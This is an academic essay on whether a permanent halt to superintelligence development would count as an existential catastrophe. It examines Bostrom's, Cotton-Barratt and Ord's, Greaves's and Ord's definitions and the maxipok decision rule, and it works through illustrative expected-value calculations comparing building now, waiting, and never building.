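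A machine might also enforce the halt. In a 2002 footnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely, and doubts that this would be a crunch. To qualify, the machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. His 2013 wording supports this doubt, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include machines. A world that keeps a superintelligence to prevent anyone from building another has not relinquished superintelligence, and anything that has gone wrong there is not stagnation.

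The most important case is people who could build superintelligence but choose not to. They clearly meet the general condition in note 14 of the 2013 paper, as long as they could develop the missing technologies easily and quickly. Bostrom's example, however, is a civilisation of superintelligent machines that hasn't yet invented everything else, where having superintelligence makes up for the missing technologies. He gives no example of a civilisation that lacks superintelligence but could rapidly acquire it.

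It is also hard to qualify under note 14. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the plutonium and the engineers to make them fairly soon. By contrast, a civilisation that halted AI research early, out of caution, would know how to resume the research but couldn't be confident of finishing it, let alone easily and quickly. To benefit from note 14, it would have to come very close to superintelligence before stopping, and have most other mature technologies within reach as well. It may have halted to avoid exactly that position, in which somebody could quickly misuse the same abilities.

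An advanced civilisation that abstains from superintelligence escapes permanent stagnation but might still count as what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One form of this is a civilisation that develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. "Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw later, so a civilisation that remains free to change its mind does not meet the definition. If it locked in its decision, its future would also have to be judged dismal, meaning that it realised only a small part of the value it might have had.

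Two contented worlds could have the same houses, hospitals and comforts, with no superintelligence in either. The first has mature technology and keeps plans for superintelligence in a vault, where its people can get them and use them. The second never reached mature technology and never will. Under the definition, only the second world is an existential catastrophe. It can be reasonable to distinguish the two, since the first has an option that the second lacks, but the result is rather strange because the difference has nothing to do with how anybody lives.

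### A catastrophe that nobody minds

Since Bostrom's test for stagnation is descriptive, the ten billion would have suffered the same class of catastrophe if they were miserable.

Bostrom counts an extinction as "premature" if it comes before technological maturity, no matter how long people have had. If the descendants of the ten billion live happily for a billion years until the sun overheats the Earth, their extinction will still be premature by this definition.

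Some of Bostrom's explanations of existential risk fit contented people badly. In 2002 he described existential risks as global and "terminal". He explained that a terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them so that they lose much of their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". His examples for a single person are death, severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. But the ten billion already live the sort of life they aspire to. One could reply that a prisoner who has grown fond of the cell is still in prison, and that people might aspire to more if they knew what they were missing. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on what people would want or ought to want.

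The 2013 paper has a similar difficulty. In it, existential risks are at least "crushing" in severity, which means they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Quality of life in the contented world is at least as high as ours and may be much higher, so it is reduced only in comparison with what it might have been.

Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* how a descriptive test of this kind can arise. One can start with a concept that refers to value and replace the evaluative words with descriptive ones that seem to pick out the same important cases. The choice of words depends on one's beliefs about values and facts, so someone with different beliefs may find the match much poorer. Technological maturity looks like such a substitute. Bostrom's general definition refers to desirable development, but his definition of stagnation leaves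 desirability out. He connects the two by arguing that a mature civilisation could produce outcomes of great value. Someone who thought the ten billion already had as good a life as anyone could want would say that they had stagnated without losing anything desirable.

Greaves also writes that no existing definition is purely descriptive, apart from those that cover extinction alone, but Bostrom says that his criteria for stagnation are purely descriptive. Both can be right, since Greaves is discussing Bostrom's general definition and Bostrom is discussing one of the classes within it. But if someone uses that class to show that the ten billion have suffered a catastrophe, the word "catastrophe" alone doesn't show that they have lost anything worth having.

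By 2013 Bostrom was readier to separate whether an event is an existential catastrophe from whether it is bad. His 2002 definition of bangs implicitly assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it really were better not to exist, he wrote, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would regard as relatively benign. He also wrote that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened.

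If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it would prevent a worse one. Its supporters could accept that classification and vote for the ban anyway. But hardly anyone hears "existential catastrophe" as a neutral technical term.

### Definitions based on expected value

Later authors have mostly tried to fix a different weakness in the definition, its treatment of permanence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. This should count as an existential catastrophe, because it is the sort of thing we should try to avoid. But if we call it one and people do escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as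 an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where value is whatever we care about and want in the world.

Their definition suits real bans much better, since nobody can be sure that a ban will last. It also allows for a loss in stages, as in their example, where humanity suffers one catastrophe when the regime takes over and another when the remaining hope of escape disappears. Similarly, a treaty against superintelligence might destroy most of the expected value of the future, and losing the last people able to do the research might destroy most of what was left.

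However, whether the ban is a catastrophe now depends on how good the contented world is and how promising the future looked before the ban. To illustrate with invented numbers, put extinction at 0 and a good, technologically mature future at 100, and suppose somebody rates the contented world at 20. Suppose also that without a ban, people will certainly try to build superintelligence, and that failure kills everyone. If they have an 80 per cent chance of success, a permanent ban reduces the expected value of the future from 80 to 20, a loss of three quarters. If the chance is 30 per cent, the ban reduces it from 30 to 20, which is hardly a catastrophe. If the chance is 10 per cent, the ban doubles the expected value, from 10 to 20. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large gain of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe". By Bostrom's definition, the ban is an existential catastrophe at all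 of these odds.

Greaves states the condition more exactly, with immediate and painless extinction as the benchmark. In simplified notation, a halt is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(halt) > α × (E − E(extinction)),

where E is the expected value of the future beforehand, the other two terms are what it would be if the halt or the extinction happened, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable. If extinction has a value of zero, the halt counts when it leaves less than a tenth of E, or less than half, depending on the choice. The ban that reduced expected value from 80 to 20 left a quarter of it, so it is a catastrophe on the looser threshold and not on the stricter one.

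These distinctions hardly matter if Bostrom's estimates are right. If the contented world contains 10¹⁷ lives, a mature civilisation would contain 10⁵², and all lives count equally, then the ban is a catastrophe even by the stricter threshold unless the chance of such a civilisation is below about one in 10³⁴. Anyone who accepts both the estimates and the impersonal view will therefore agree with Bostrom under either definition. People who reject one or the other may not, because the expected-value definition, unlike Bostrom's, leaves open for them whether the ban is a catastrophe.

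Greaves prefers to ask what difference an event would make if it happened, rather than what we would learn from news of it. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and the public finds out years later. The discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened earlier. Similarly, if historians in the contented world discovered that nobody could ever rebuild the lost expertise, their discovery would not be the catastrophe.

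It is less clear whether a halt has to be an event to count as a catastrophe. Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, raises this question about existential catastrophes in general, and also asks whether they have to look catastrophic. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so that failing to achieve something extremely good is a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think in terms of events, because if life never arises on a planet where it might have, it seems forced to call this a catastrophe that lasts billions of years. Greaves likewise thinks one might not call it a catastrophe if humanity never settles space, though an event that made settlement much less likely could still be one. A treaty that ends research on superintelligence is such an event. If people lose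 interest and never return to the subject, humanity has stagnated in Bostrom's sense, but there may be no event for the other definitions to apply to.

### Ord and the idea of potential

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) returned to defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The contented world has not collapsed, so it would have to be a dystopia. Ord describes a dystopia as a civilisation that is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which does not obviously describe ten billion healthy people at peace.

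Ord does allow for dystopias that their inhabitants want. His examples, which Aird quotes in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some important injustice. Aird notes that the people in such a world may never realise anything has gone wrong, and that whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral theory. Both of these worlds have a flaw that is easy to identify, whereas the most one can say about the ten billion is that they could have had something far better.

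The general definition gives a clearer answer. Ord understands humanity's potential as the set of all futures still open to it, including everything it could achieve by means not yet invented. An irreversible halt removes many of these futures, including, on most transhumanist views, the best ones. It therefore destroys much of humanity's potential, but whether it destroys enough to count as an existential catastrophe depends on the value of the futures that remain.

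It is harder to say whether a halt is a catastrophe if people could reverse it but never do. Greaves considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. On that reading, people who are free to lift a ban have lost no potential, however unlikely they are to lift it. Another reading, which Greaves also finds in Ord, defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. If the best course is to lift the ban, then a ban that people could lift again leaves potential intact. Greaves rejects both readings because they don't count a dictatorship that is very likely to last as an existential catastrophe, and concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value. This seems right for dictatorships. When people keep a ban of their own free will, it is less obvious that we should ignore the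 difference between being unable to lift it and choosing not to.

### Whose values are in the definition?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024, first released as a working paper in 2021) gives the fullest statement of the objection that Bostrom's definition builds in values without saying so. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that mainly combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism, and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

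In Cremer and Kemp's best example, which is very close to the world of ten billion, humanity lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war in the near future. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

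Putting two things in one category doesn't make them equally bad, but Bostrom also calls stagnation and the other classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, on the grounds that they would involve similarly enormous losses of expected value. The objection is fair against that claim, which assumes that the loss of future value is what matters most about extinction. Someone who thinks the worst thing about a nuclear war is that it kills eight billion people will not accept this assumption.

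Torres has made a related criticism. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) starts from Bostrom's account of scope, in which an existential risk affects "all generations that could come to exist in the future" as well as the present population. The definition therefore includes people who might never exist. In later essays, Torres argued that the whole idea of existential risk carries transhumanist and utilitarian commitments.

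It is unclear how few people share these commitments. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of them men, with a median age in the early thirties. These figures show that the labels are unpopular among philosophers and that organised transhumanists were an unusual group, but not what most people would think about a permanent end to technological progress. Cremer and Kemp call for more research on what the public wants from the far future. They also grant that an unrepresentative view can be correct.

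The force of the objection is easier to see with a different benchmark. Somebody could define moral maturity as a condition close to the greatest justice and kindness that people can feasibly attain, and say that a humanity which never reaches it has permanently stagnated. By that standard the ten billion might be doing very well, while a civilisation that had filled the galaxy with computers might be a catastrophe. Bostrom could call the second world a flawed realisation, if it was bad enough, but his scheme would still class a people that becomes just and stays technologically modest as stagnant, whatever else they have achieved. The choice to measure stagnation by technology rests on reasons about value.

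Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom with making his commitments visible. They are more suspicious of definitions in terms of "value" or "potential", which sound neutral but can hide the same commitments. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell which risks threaten our potential until we have some idea of what it is. They propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who are more sympathetic to the broad concept, also recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate. This seems sensible for an argument about banning superintelligence, where it is easy to use "extinction" for outcomes in which everyone dies and "permanent stagnation" for those in which they don't.

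### Keeping options open

Bostrom argues that we may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he says, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and to steer towards it. He wants humanity to gain much greater knowledge, better judgement, a greater ability to cooperate, and far more technology and resources, without corrupting its values. An existential catastrophe would prevent this, so people with very different values have a reason to avoid one, including those who are neither transhumanists nor utilitarians.

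He adds a story about a perfectly reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they would risk choosing a future that only seemed best at the time. The ten billion's ancestors made a similar choice. They may have been right about superintelligence, but they decided for a thousand generations based on what they happened to know. Someone who suspects, but isn't sure, that enhancement and artificial minds are worthless has a reason not to settle the question for everyone who will ever live.

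This answer doesn't depend on Bostrom's values, but it also applies to building superintelligence. A superintelligence that nobody could switch off might close more options than any treaty, including the option of living without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that gaining certain technologies before we have enough insight and coordination could doom a civilisation, and that the shortest path may not be the best. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can't hover indefinitely because it would run out of fuel, and so must keep enough thrust to reach space. The comparison is an argument against staying put for ever, but perhaps humanity, unlike the rocket, can wait while engineers check the design. Someone who wants to keep options open should therefore be wary of both a permanent ban and a hasty attempt, and should find a long delay quite attractive.

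The argument also assumes that those who inherit the options will use them well. Bostrom recognises this when he asks that our values not be corrupted in the process. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose badly when he heard the Sirens, and people who expect great power to corrupt their descendants might want to bind them in the same way. Cremer and Kemp argue more generally that nobody wants to preserve every option. We want to rule out dystopias, and we need some view of what is good to recognise them. This weakens Bostrom's claim to neutrality, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether the contented world should itself be ruled out.

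The argument also cannot show that a permanent halt is about as bad as extinction. Extinction leaves no options, but after a halt the ten billion people can still think about what is valuable, reform their institutions, make art, and grow wiser and better at cooperating. They lack the technology to act on some of the conclusions they might reach. That may be a serious loss, but showing that it is comparable to extinction requires estimating the value of the options they gave up, and that means counting the enormous numbers of possible lives that the argument was supposed to avoid relying on.

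Bostrom's definition and his argument about options also lead to different conclusions when a ban is freely kept. Suppose that every generation of the ten billion reviews the ban, understands the case against it, and could lift it and resume the research, though success would take a long time. Every generation chooses to keep the ban. Because these people never reach technological maturity and could not do so quickly, they are permanently stagnant by Bostrom's definition. But they have kept the option of trying, so the argument from keeping options open gives no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

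## How the decision rule ranks building, waiting and never building

Classifying a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe doesn't settle whether to choose one. Bostrom offers a decision rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. He recommends it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and calls it a rule of thumb "at best", because preventing such catastrophes is clearly not the only moral end.

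Bostrom wanted the rule to help people set priorities. He argues that altruism is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects" and should go where it does by far the most good. The rule makes it easy for a philanthropist to choose between a new opera house and a search for dangerous asteroids, and the caveat hardly matters there. Giving up superintelligence permanently is a harder case, because one option is a catastrophe by definition, yet many people would be glad to live with it.

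In 2002 Bostrom described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule", under which an outcome only has to be good enough. All acceptable outcomes count equally, and so do all catastrophes. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Someone is roughly applying maximin if they prefer a permanent ban because they think its worst outcome is comfortable stagnation, while the worst outcome of building is extinction. But any action could end in extinction. Bostrom's example is that a vacuum collapse could have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. If the worst case is always the same, he says, maximin implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. A supporter of the ban therefore needs to argue from how likely and how good the various outcomes are.

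### The three choices as a calculation

Bostrom states maxipok in words only, but a simple formula makes its consequences easier to see. Let p(t) be the chance that building superintelligence at time t ends in existential catastrophe, and let b be the yearly risk of such a catastrophe from everything else, such as engineered plagues. The chance of an acceptable outcome is then

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)) for building at time t, and

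0 for never building.

The first factor is the chance of getting through t years unharmed, and the second is the chance that the attempt then succeeds. The formula assumes that success ends the background risk and that humanity has no other route to technological maturity. The zero comes directly from Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation.

Never building therefore loses to any gamble with p below 1, even one with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone.

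For a less extreme case, suppose that building now carries a risk of 20 per cent, and that a century of safety research would reduce it to 5 per cent. Suppose also that b is 0.1 per cent a year. (Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, assumed this rate of extinction, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century.) If every failure kills everyone, the choices compare as follows:

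| Choice | Chance of an acceptable outcome | Chance that people are alive in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Build now at 20% risk | 80% | 80% |
| Wait 100 years, then build at 5% risk | 86% | 86% |
| Never build | 0% | 90% |

Someone who cared only about getting through the next hundred years would rank never building first, and a strict follower of maxipok would rank it last.

The advantage of waiting over building now is fairly fragile. If the background risk, b, were above about 0.17 per cent a year, the century of waiting would lose more than the research gained. Bostrom cites an informal poll of experts whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, or over 0.2 per cent a year. But that estimate covers all causes of extinction, including superintelligence, which b excludes, so it can't simply be used as b. No plausible change in b would make never building the best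 option, because its score doesn't depend on b.

### When further waiting stops paying

Another year of waiting exposes humanity to another year of background risk, but it also allows another year of research. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the point at which the two balance:

−p′(t) = b × (1 − p(t)).

The left side is how fast research is reducing the risk of building. Waiting improves the odds as long as the left side is larger than the right. If building carries a 20 per cent risk and the background rate is 0.1 per cent, each year of research has to reduce the risk of building by at least 0.08 percentage points to justify waiting.

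If research reduces the risk by a constant proportion k each year, the best moment to build comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = b / (b + k).

A fall from 20 to 5 per cent over a century means that k is about 1.4 per cent a year. The best time to build is then after about 79 years, when the risk is down to 6.7 per cent and the chance of an acceptable outcome is 86.2 per cent. Waiting the full century gives 86.0 per cent, so the exact date matters very little. But waiting more than about 210 years gives a lower chance than building at the start. After a thousand years the chance is 37 per cent, and nearly all the loss comes from the background risk.

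With faster research, people should accept much less risk. If k is 10 per cent a year, the best time to build is when the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, which would take 30 years if it started at 20 per cent. But a government that feared for its own survival might use a higher figure for b than humanity as a whole should. If it put its yearly chance of destruction by its enemies at 1 per cent, the same formula would lead it to build at a risk of about 9 per cent. Research that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 would then make the world more dangerous in one respect, because this government would now build while it was still too early for everyone else.

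Suppose people eliminate the background risk, so that b is zero, and research keeps reducing p without ever bringing it to zero. Each year it is then better to wait than to build, so people who follow maxipok one year at a time will wait forever and never build, which is the outcome they ranked last. A cautious society could therefore stagnate permanently without anyone having decided to give up superintelligence. To avoid this, people need to settle in advance on a date for building or on a level of risk that is low enough.

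### Why delay costs little and forfeiture costs nearly everything

*Astronomical Waste* begins with a calculation that seems to favor haste. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars, that advanced computers could draw 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time, so each century of delay in settling it means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second. Dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

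Bostrom nonetheless puts safety before speed, because any realistic delay is short compared with the lifespan of galaxies. He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, 10 million years accounts for one per cent of that value. On the same assumptions, and leaving out background risk, lowering the danger of superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would justify waiting nearly 160 million years.

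The lives lost per second are therefore a poor argument against a pause. A century's pause loses one ten-millionth of a billion-year future through delay alone. The background risk during the pause matters much more, because at 0.1 per cent a year it does about a million times as much expected harm as the lost time. A permanent halt loses all of that future except whatever the contented world itself is worth. So the same utilitarian can accept an enormous delay for a little extra safety and still think it a disaster never to build.

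This ranking depends on counting a life in the distant future as much as a life now, as Bostrom notes utilitarians usually do. Someone who discounted future value at 1 per cent a year would accept about one year of delay, instead of ten million, to reduce the risk by one percentage point. They would also see much less difference between a very long delay and a permanent one.

People who campaign for a temporary halt have to judge how likely it is to become permanent. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence. Bensinger accepts that the world might stop for too long, but thinks it is much more likely to do too little.

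The more dangerous it is to build now, the higher the chance of permanence a ban can carry and still be the better choice. Suppose people impose a ban that they mean to lift after a century, when the risk from building will be 5 per cent, but that they may never lift. In the earlier example, the ban gives a better chance of an acceptable outcome than building at once only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 7 per cent. If building now carried a risk of 50 per cent, the ban would be the better choice even with a 40 per cent chance of becoming permanent. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* estimates the chance of an indefinite pause at more than 1 per cent but, on certain assumptions, less than 10. That estimate doesn't assume that a ban is in place, and the chance would presumably be higher once governments had imposed one. Under maxipok, then, an advocate of a ban has to argue both that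 building now is dangerous and that somebody will eventually lift the ban.

### Giving the contented world a value

The zero for never building is the least believable number in the calculation. To replace it, put extinction at 0 and a good mature future at 1, and let v be the value of the contented world on that scale. Leaving out background risk, building has an expected value of 1 − p and never building has a value of v. Never building is then better than building if

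v > 1 − p.

Estimates of v can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, depending on what one counts. The first row of the table below divides Bostrom's most cautious figure for Earth, 10¹⁶ lives, by his figure of 10⁵² for computer minds in space. The Earth figure assumes a billion people alive at a time. Assuming ten billion would make v ten times as large, which makes no important difference. The last two rows use invented values.

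| Assumption about the contented world | v | Never building wins if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally; a mature civilisation runs minds on computers in space | 10⁻³⁶ | 1 − 10⁻³⁶ |
| All lives count equally; a mature civilisation settles space with biological humans | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |
| It has half the value of a good mature future | 0.5 | 50% |
| It is nearly as good as a mature future | 0.9 | 10% |

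The first assumption gives almost the same answer as maxipok. Under the third, a risk above one half is enough, and this assumption doesn't require an exotic theory of value. If humanity never settled space or moved into computers, a mature civilisation on Earth might have about as many people as the contented world, and v would depend mostly on how much better their lives were. The tiny values of v come almost entirely from the number of lives in space.

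*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" that can help readers test their own estimates. A hundred billion people live in it at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free, with war replaced by bargaining and the natural world restored. MacAskill and Assadi judge, by their own common-sense intuitions, that no possible future is good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Anyone who agrees must assign the utopia a v of at least 0.001, which is far below one half but 10³³ times the figure in the first row. The contented world would presumably rate somewhat lower, because the utopia has more people and its science and technology continue to advance.

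A high v also has awkward consequences. It fits most naturally with the view that goodness has an upper limit and that a pleasant world on Earth already comes close to it. MacAskill and Assadi object that, on such a view, the value of our actions depends on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, because their happiness uses up some of the available goodness. They also find it very hard to believe that badness has a limit, since one can always add more suffering. If the best future is hardly better than a utopia on Earth, while the worst could fill some 10²² star systems with torment, then even a tiny chance of the worst makes human survival not worth the risk. A supporter of the permanent ban might welcome part of this, because people who never leave Earth can't fill the galaxies with suffering, but the same reasoning could favour extinction over the ban.

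Even without such a limit, the contented world can have a respectable value if we doubt that the alternative would last. The formula assumes that success ends the background risk. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, an online digest of a critique of the astronomical estimates, explains that a high continuing risk makes future centuries worth less, because humanity may not live to see them. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1 per cent after people built superintelligence, civilisation would last another thousand years on average. In a thousand years nobody could settle a star more than a thousand light years away, and most of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would never exist. The contented world would then compare much better, provided that it was no more fragile.

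Bostrom has an answer to this in his 2013 paper. He expects a mature civilisation to be much safer than ours because no disaster on one planet could destroy all of its colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and superintelligent advisers would foresee more dangers. These are sensible reasons to expect the risk to fall. But for v to be as low as 10⁻³⁶, the risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there for billions of years, and it's hard to be confident of that.

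Life could also keep improving without superintelligence, at least for some centuries. *The AI Dilemma* extends a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI raises both economic growth and existential risk. Allowing for growth from sources other than AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If medicine and farming keep improving under a ban, the potential gain from superintelligence is smaller than a comparison with today's living standards would suggest.

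### A permanent ban has to beat waiting as well

Comparing never building only with building now makes the case for a permanent ban look stronger than it is. With v at 0.5 and a risk of 95 per cent, never building is clearly better than building now, but if a century of research would cut the risk to 5 per cent, waiting is better than both. For a permanent ban to be the best choice, v must exceed the chance of success at every future date, after allowing for the background risk of waiting until then. In the original example the best chance was about 86 per cent, so the contented world would have to be worth more than 0.86 of a good mature future. Someone who favours a permanent ban therefore has to expect superintelligence to remain very dangerous however long people work on the problem, and not just with present methods, or think that it would add little to a life that is already good.

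This comparison assumes that a successful attempt leads to a future worth 1. Many futures that avoid catastrophe could be much worse than that, and MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* for improving the futures in which humanity survives as well as preventing disasters. If the average success were worth only 0.6, building at a 20 per cent risk would have an expected value of 0.48, slightly less than a contented world worth 0.5. Someone who doubts that people would use superintelligence well therefore has a reason to favour the ban, even if the technology does what its builders intend, and also a reason to wait and improve human institutions first.

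### Tiny chances of enormous value

With v at 10⁻³⁶, expected value favours building superintelligence even if the chance of success is one in 10³⁵ and failure kills everyone. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous good outweigh any ordinary good in this way. The standard illustration is the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play.

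Bostrom's paper contains a calculation of the same kind. He gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1 per cent chance of being right, and concludes that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his starting figures give 10³⁰. This mistake of ten orders of magnitude makes no difference to the argument, which is perhaps a reason to be wary of it. Bostrom stresses in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

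An upper limit on value would remove the fanaticism but bring the difficulties that MacAskill and Assadi raise. One could also refuse to gamble on chances below some threshold, though any threshold looks arbitrary. Fanaticism usually comes from multiplying probabilities by huge amounts of value. Maxipok doesn't do this, but it also favours the gamble at one in 10³⁵, or at any smaller nonzero chance, because it assigns zero to the contented world.

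This objection is strong against the claim that never building ranks below every gamble, but much weaker against the case for building at moderate risk. To prefer a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of success, one only needs to think that the contented world has less than 80 per cent of the value of a good mature future, which doesn't require multiplying anything by 10⁵².

### What a yes-or-no category hides

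A more general complaint about maxipok is that it sorts a continuous range of futures into two groups. Suppose a plateau counted as a catastrophe only if it had less than a tenth of the value of a good mature future, which is close to the stricter of the thresholds Greaves suggests. If v were 0.09, the contented world would be a catastrophe, and never building would rank below any gamble. If v were 0.11, the contented world would be an acceptable outcome, and never building would rank above every gamble, since a ban would certainly produce that world if there were no background risk. A change of 0.02 in v would therefore move the ban from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Bostrom's own definition avoids this jump because it classifies the plateau by its technology, but it keeps the ban at the bottom even if v is 0.99.

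MacAskill and Assadi press a similar complaint about futures that avoid catastrophe. They imagine that terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would reduce the chance of this from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, although it makes the future worse on balance. They measure this by splitting the effect of an action into two parts:

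change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. A 0 marks the situation without the action, and a 1 marks the situation with it. In the example, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05. Maxipok counts only the first part. The formula assigns catastrophes zero value, so evaluating a permanent ban on superintelligence requires another term for the value of the plateau.

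Ignoring the second part would do little harm if nearly all futures were either close to the best or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and they quote Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad. One reason to believe Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation might gradually reach a near-perfect state. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps to avoid finding out. Another reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would then be worth little by comparison. They are undecided about this, but note that different groups may divide up space and use their shares differently, which would leave the total value anywhere between the extremes.

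Cotton-Barratt objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, his collected forum posts, that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. He says we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might have adopted. He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy in the discussion under *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of MacAskill and Assadi's paper. He suggests that most things that could lock humanity out of the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it might otherwise have had, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes.

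This is a fair defence of maxipok as a guide for philanthropists, who mostly choose among ways to make catastrophe less likely. It is a weaker defence of using maxipok to rank a permanent ban. The rule is usually reliable because, as Cotton-Barratt says, most catastrophes are dreadful. But supporters and opponents of the ban disagree about whether the contented world is an exception, so the rule gives little guidance on that case.

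Rejecting maxipok doesn't make a permanent ban attractive either. MacAskill and Assadi want people to postpone irreversible decisions through measures such as international agreements that slow the development of AGI, and clauses under which major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. A treaty against superintelligence with such a clause would delay it, and each generation could extend the delay. A treaty meant to be permanent would be the kind of lock-in they warn about.

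Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. That seems right about extinction, but it doesn't apply to permanent stagnation, because governments that all want to prevent extinction may disagree completely about whether a peaceful world without superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

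## Whether a permanent halt is a loss on other views of value

Nearly all of the contented world's loss in these calculations consists of lives that never begin. On a person-affecting view that is no loss, so the case against a permanent halt has to rest mainly on how the halt affects people who exist.

### A delay of eighty years

If a future is desirable only when people now alive get to share in it, as Bostrom supposed in his 2002 aside, it hardly matters whether a halt is permanent. For a woman of forty, a ban that ends after eighty years is as bad as one that never ends, because she will be dead either way, so she can't share the utilitarian's tolerance of a long pause. This reading of "desirable" also implies that every earlier generation suffered an existential catastrophe, because all of them died before any such transition. That is an odd use of the term, but it doesn't reduce her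 loss.

A wider person-affecting view also counts people who will exist whatever anyone decides about AI. This restores some of the difference between a long ban and a permanent one, because a permanent ban also deprives later generations of the cures. But a decision this large would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so there might be hardly anyone who would have existed either way.

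### Forty years against 1,400

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the interests of existing people, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to build superintelligence will die anyway, most within a few decades.

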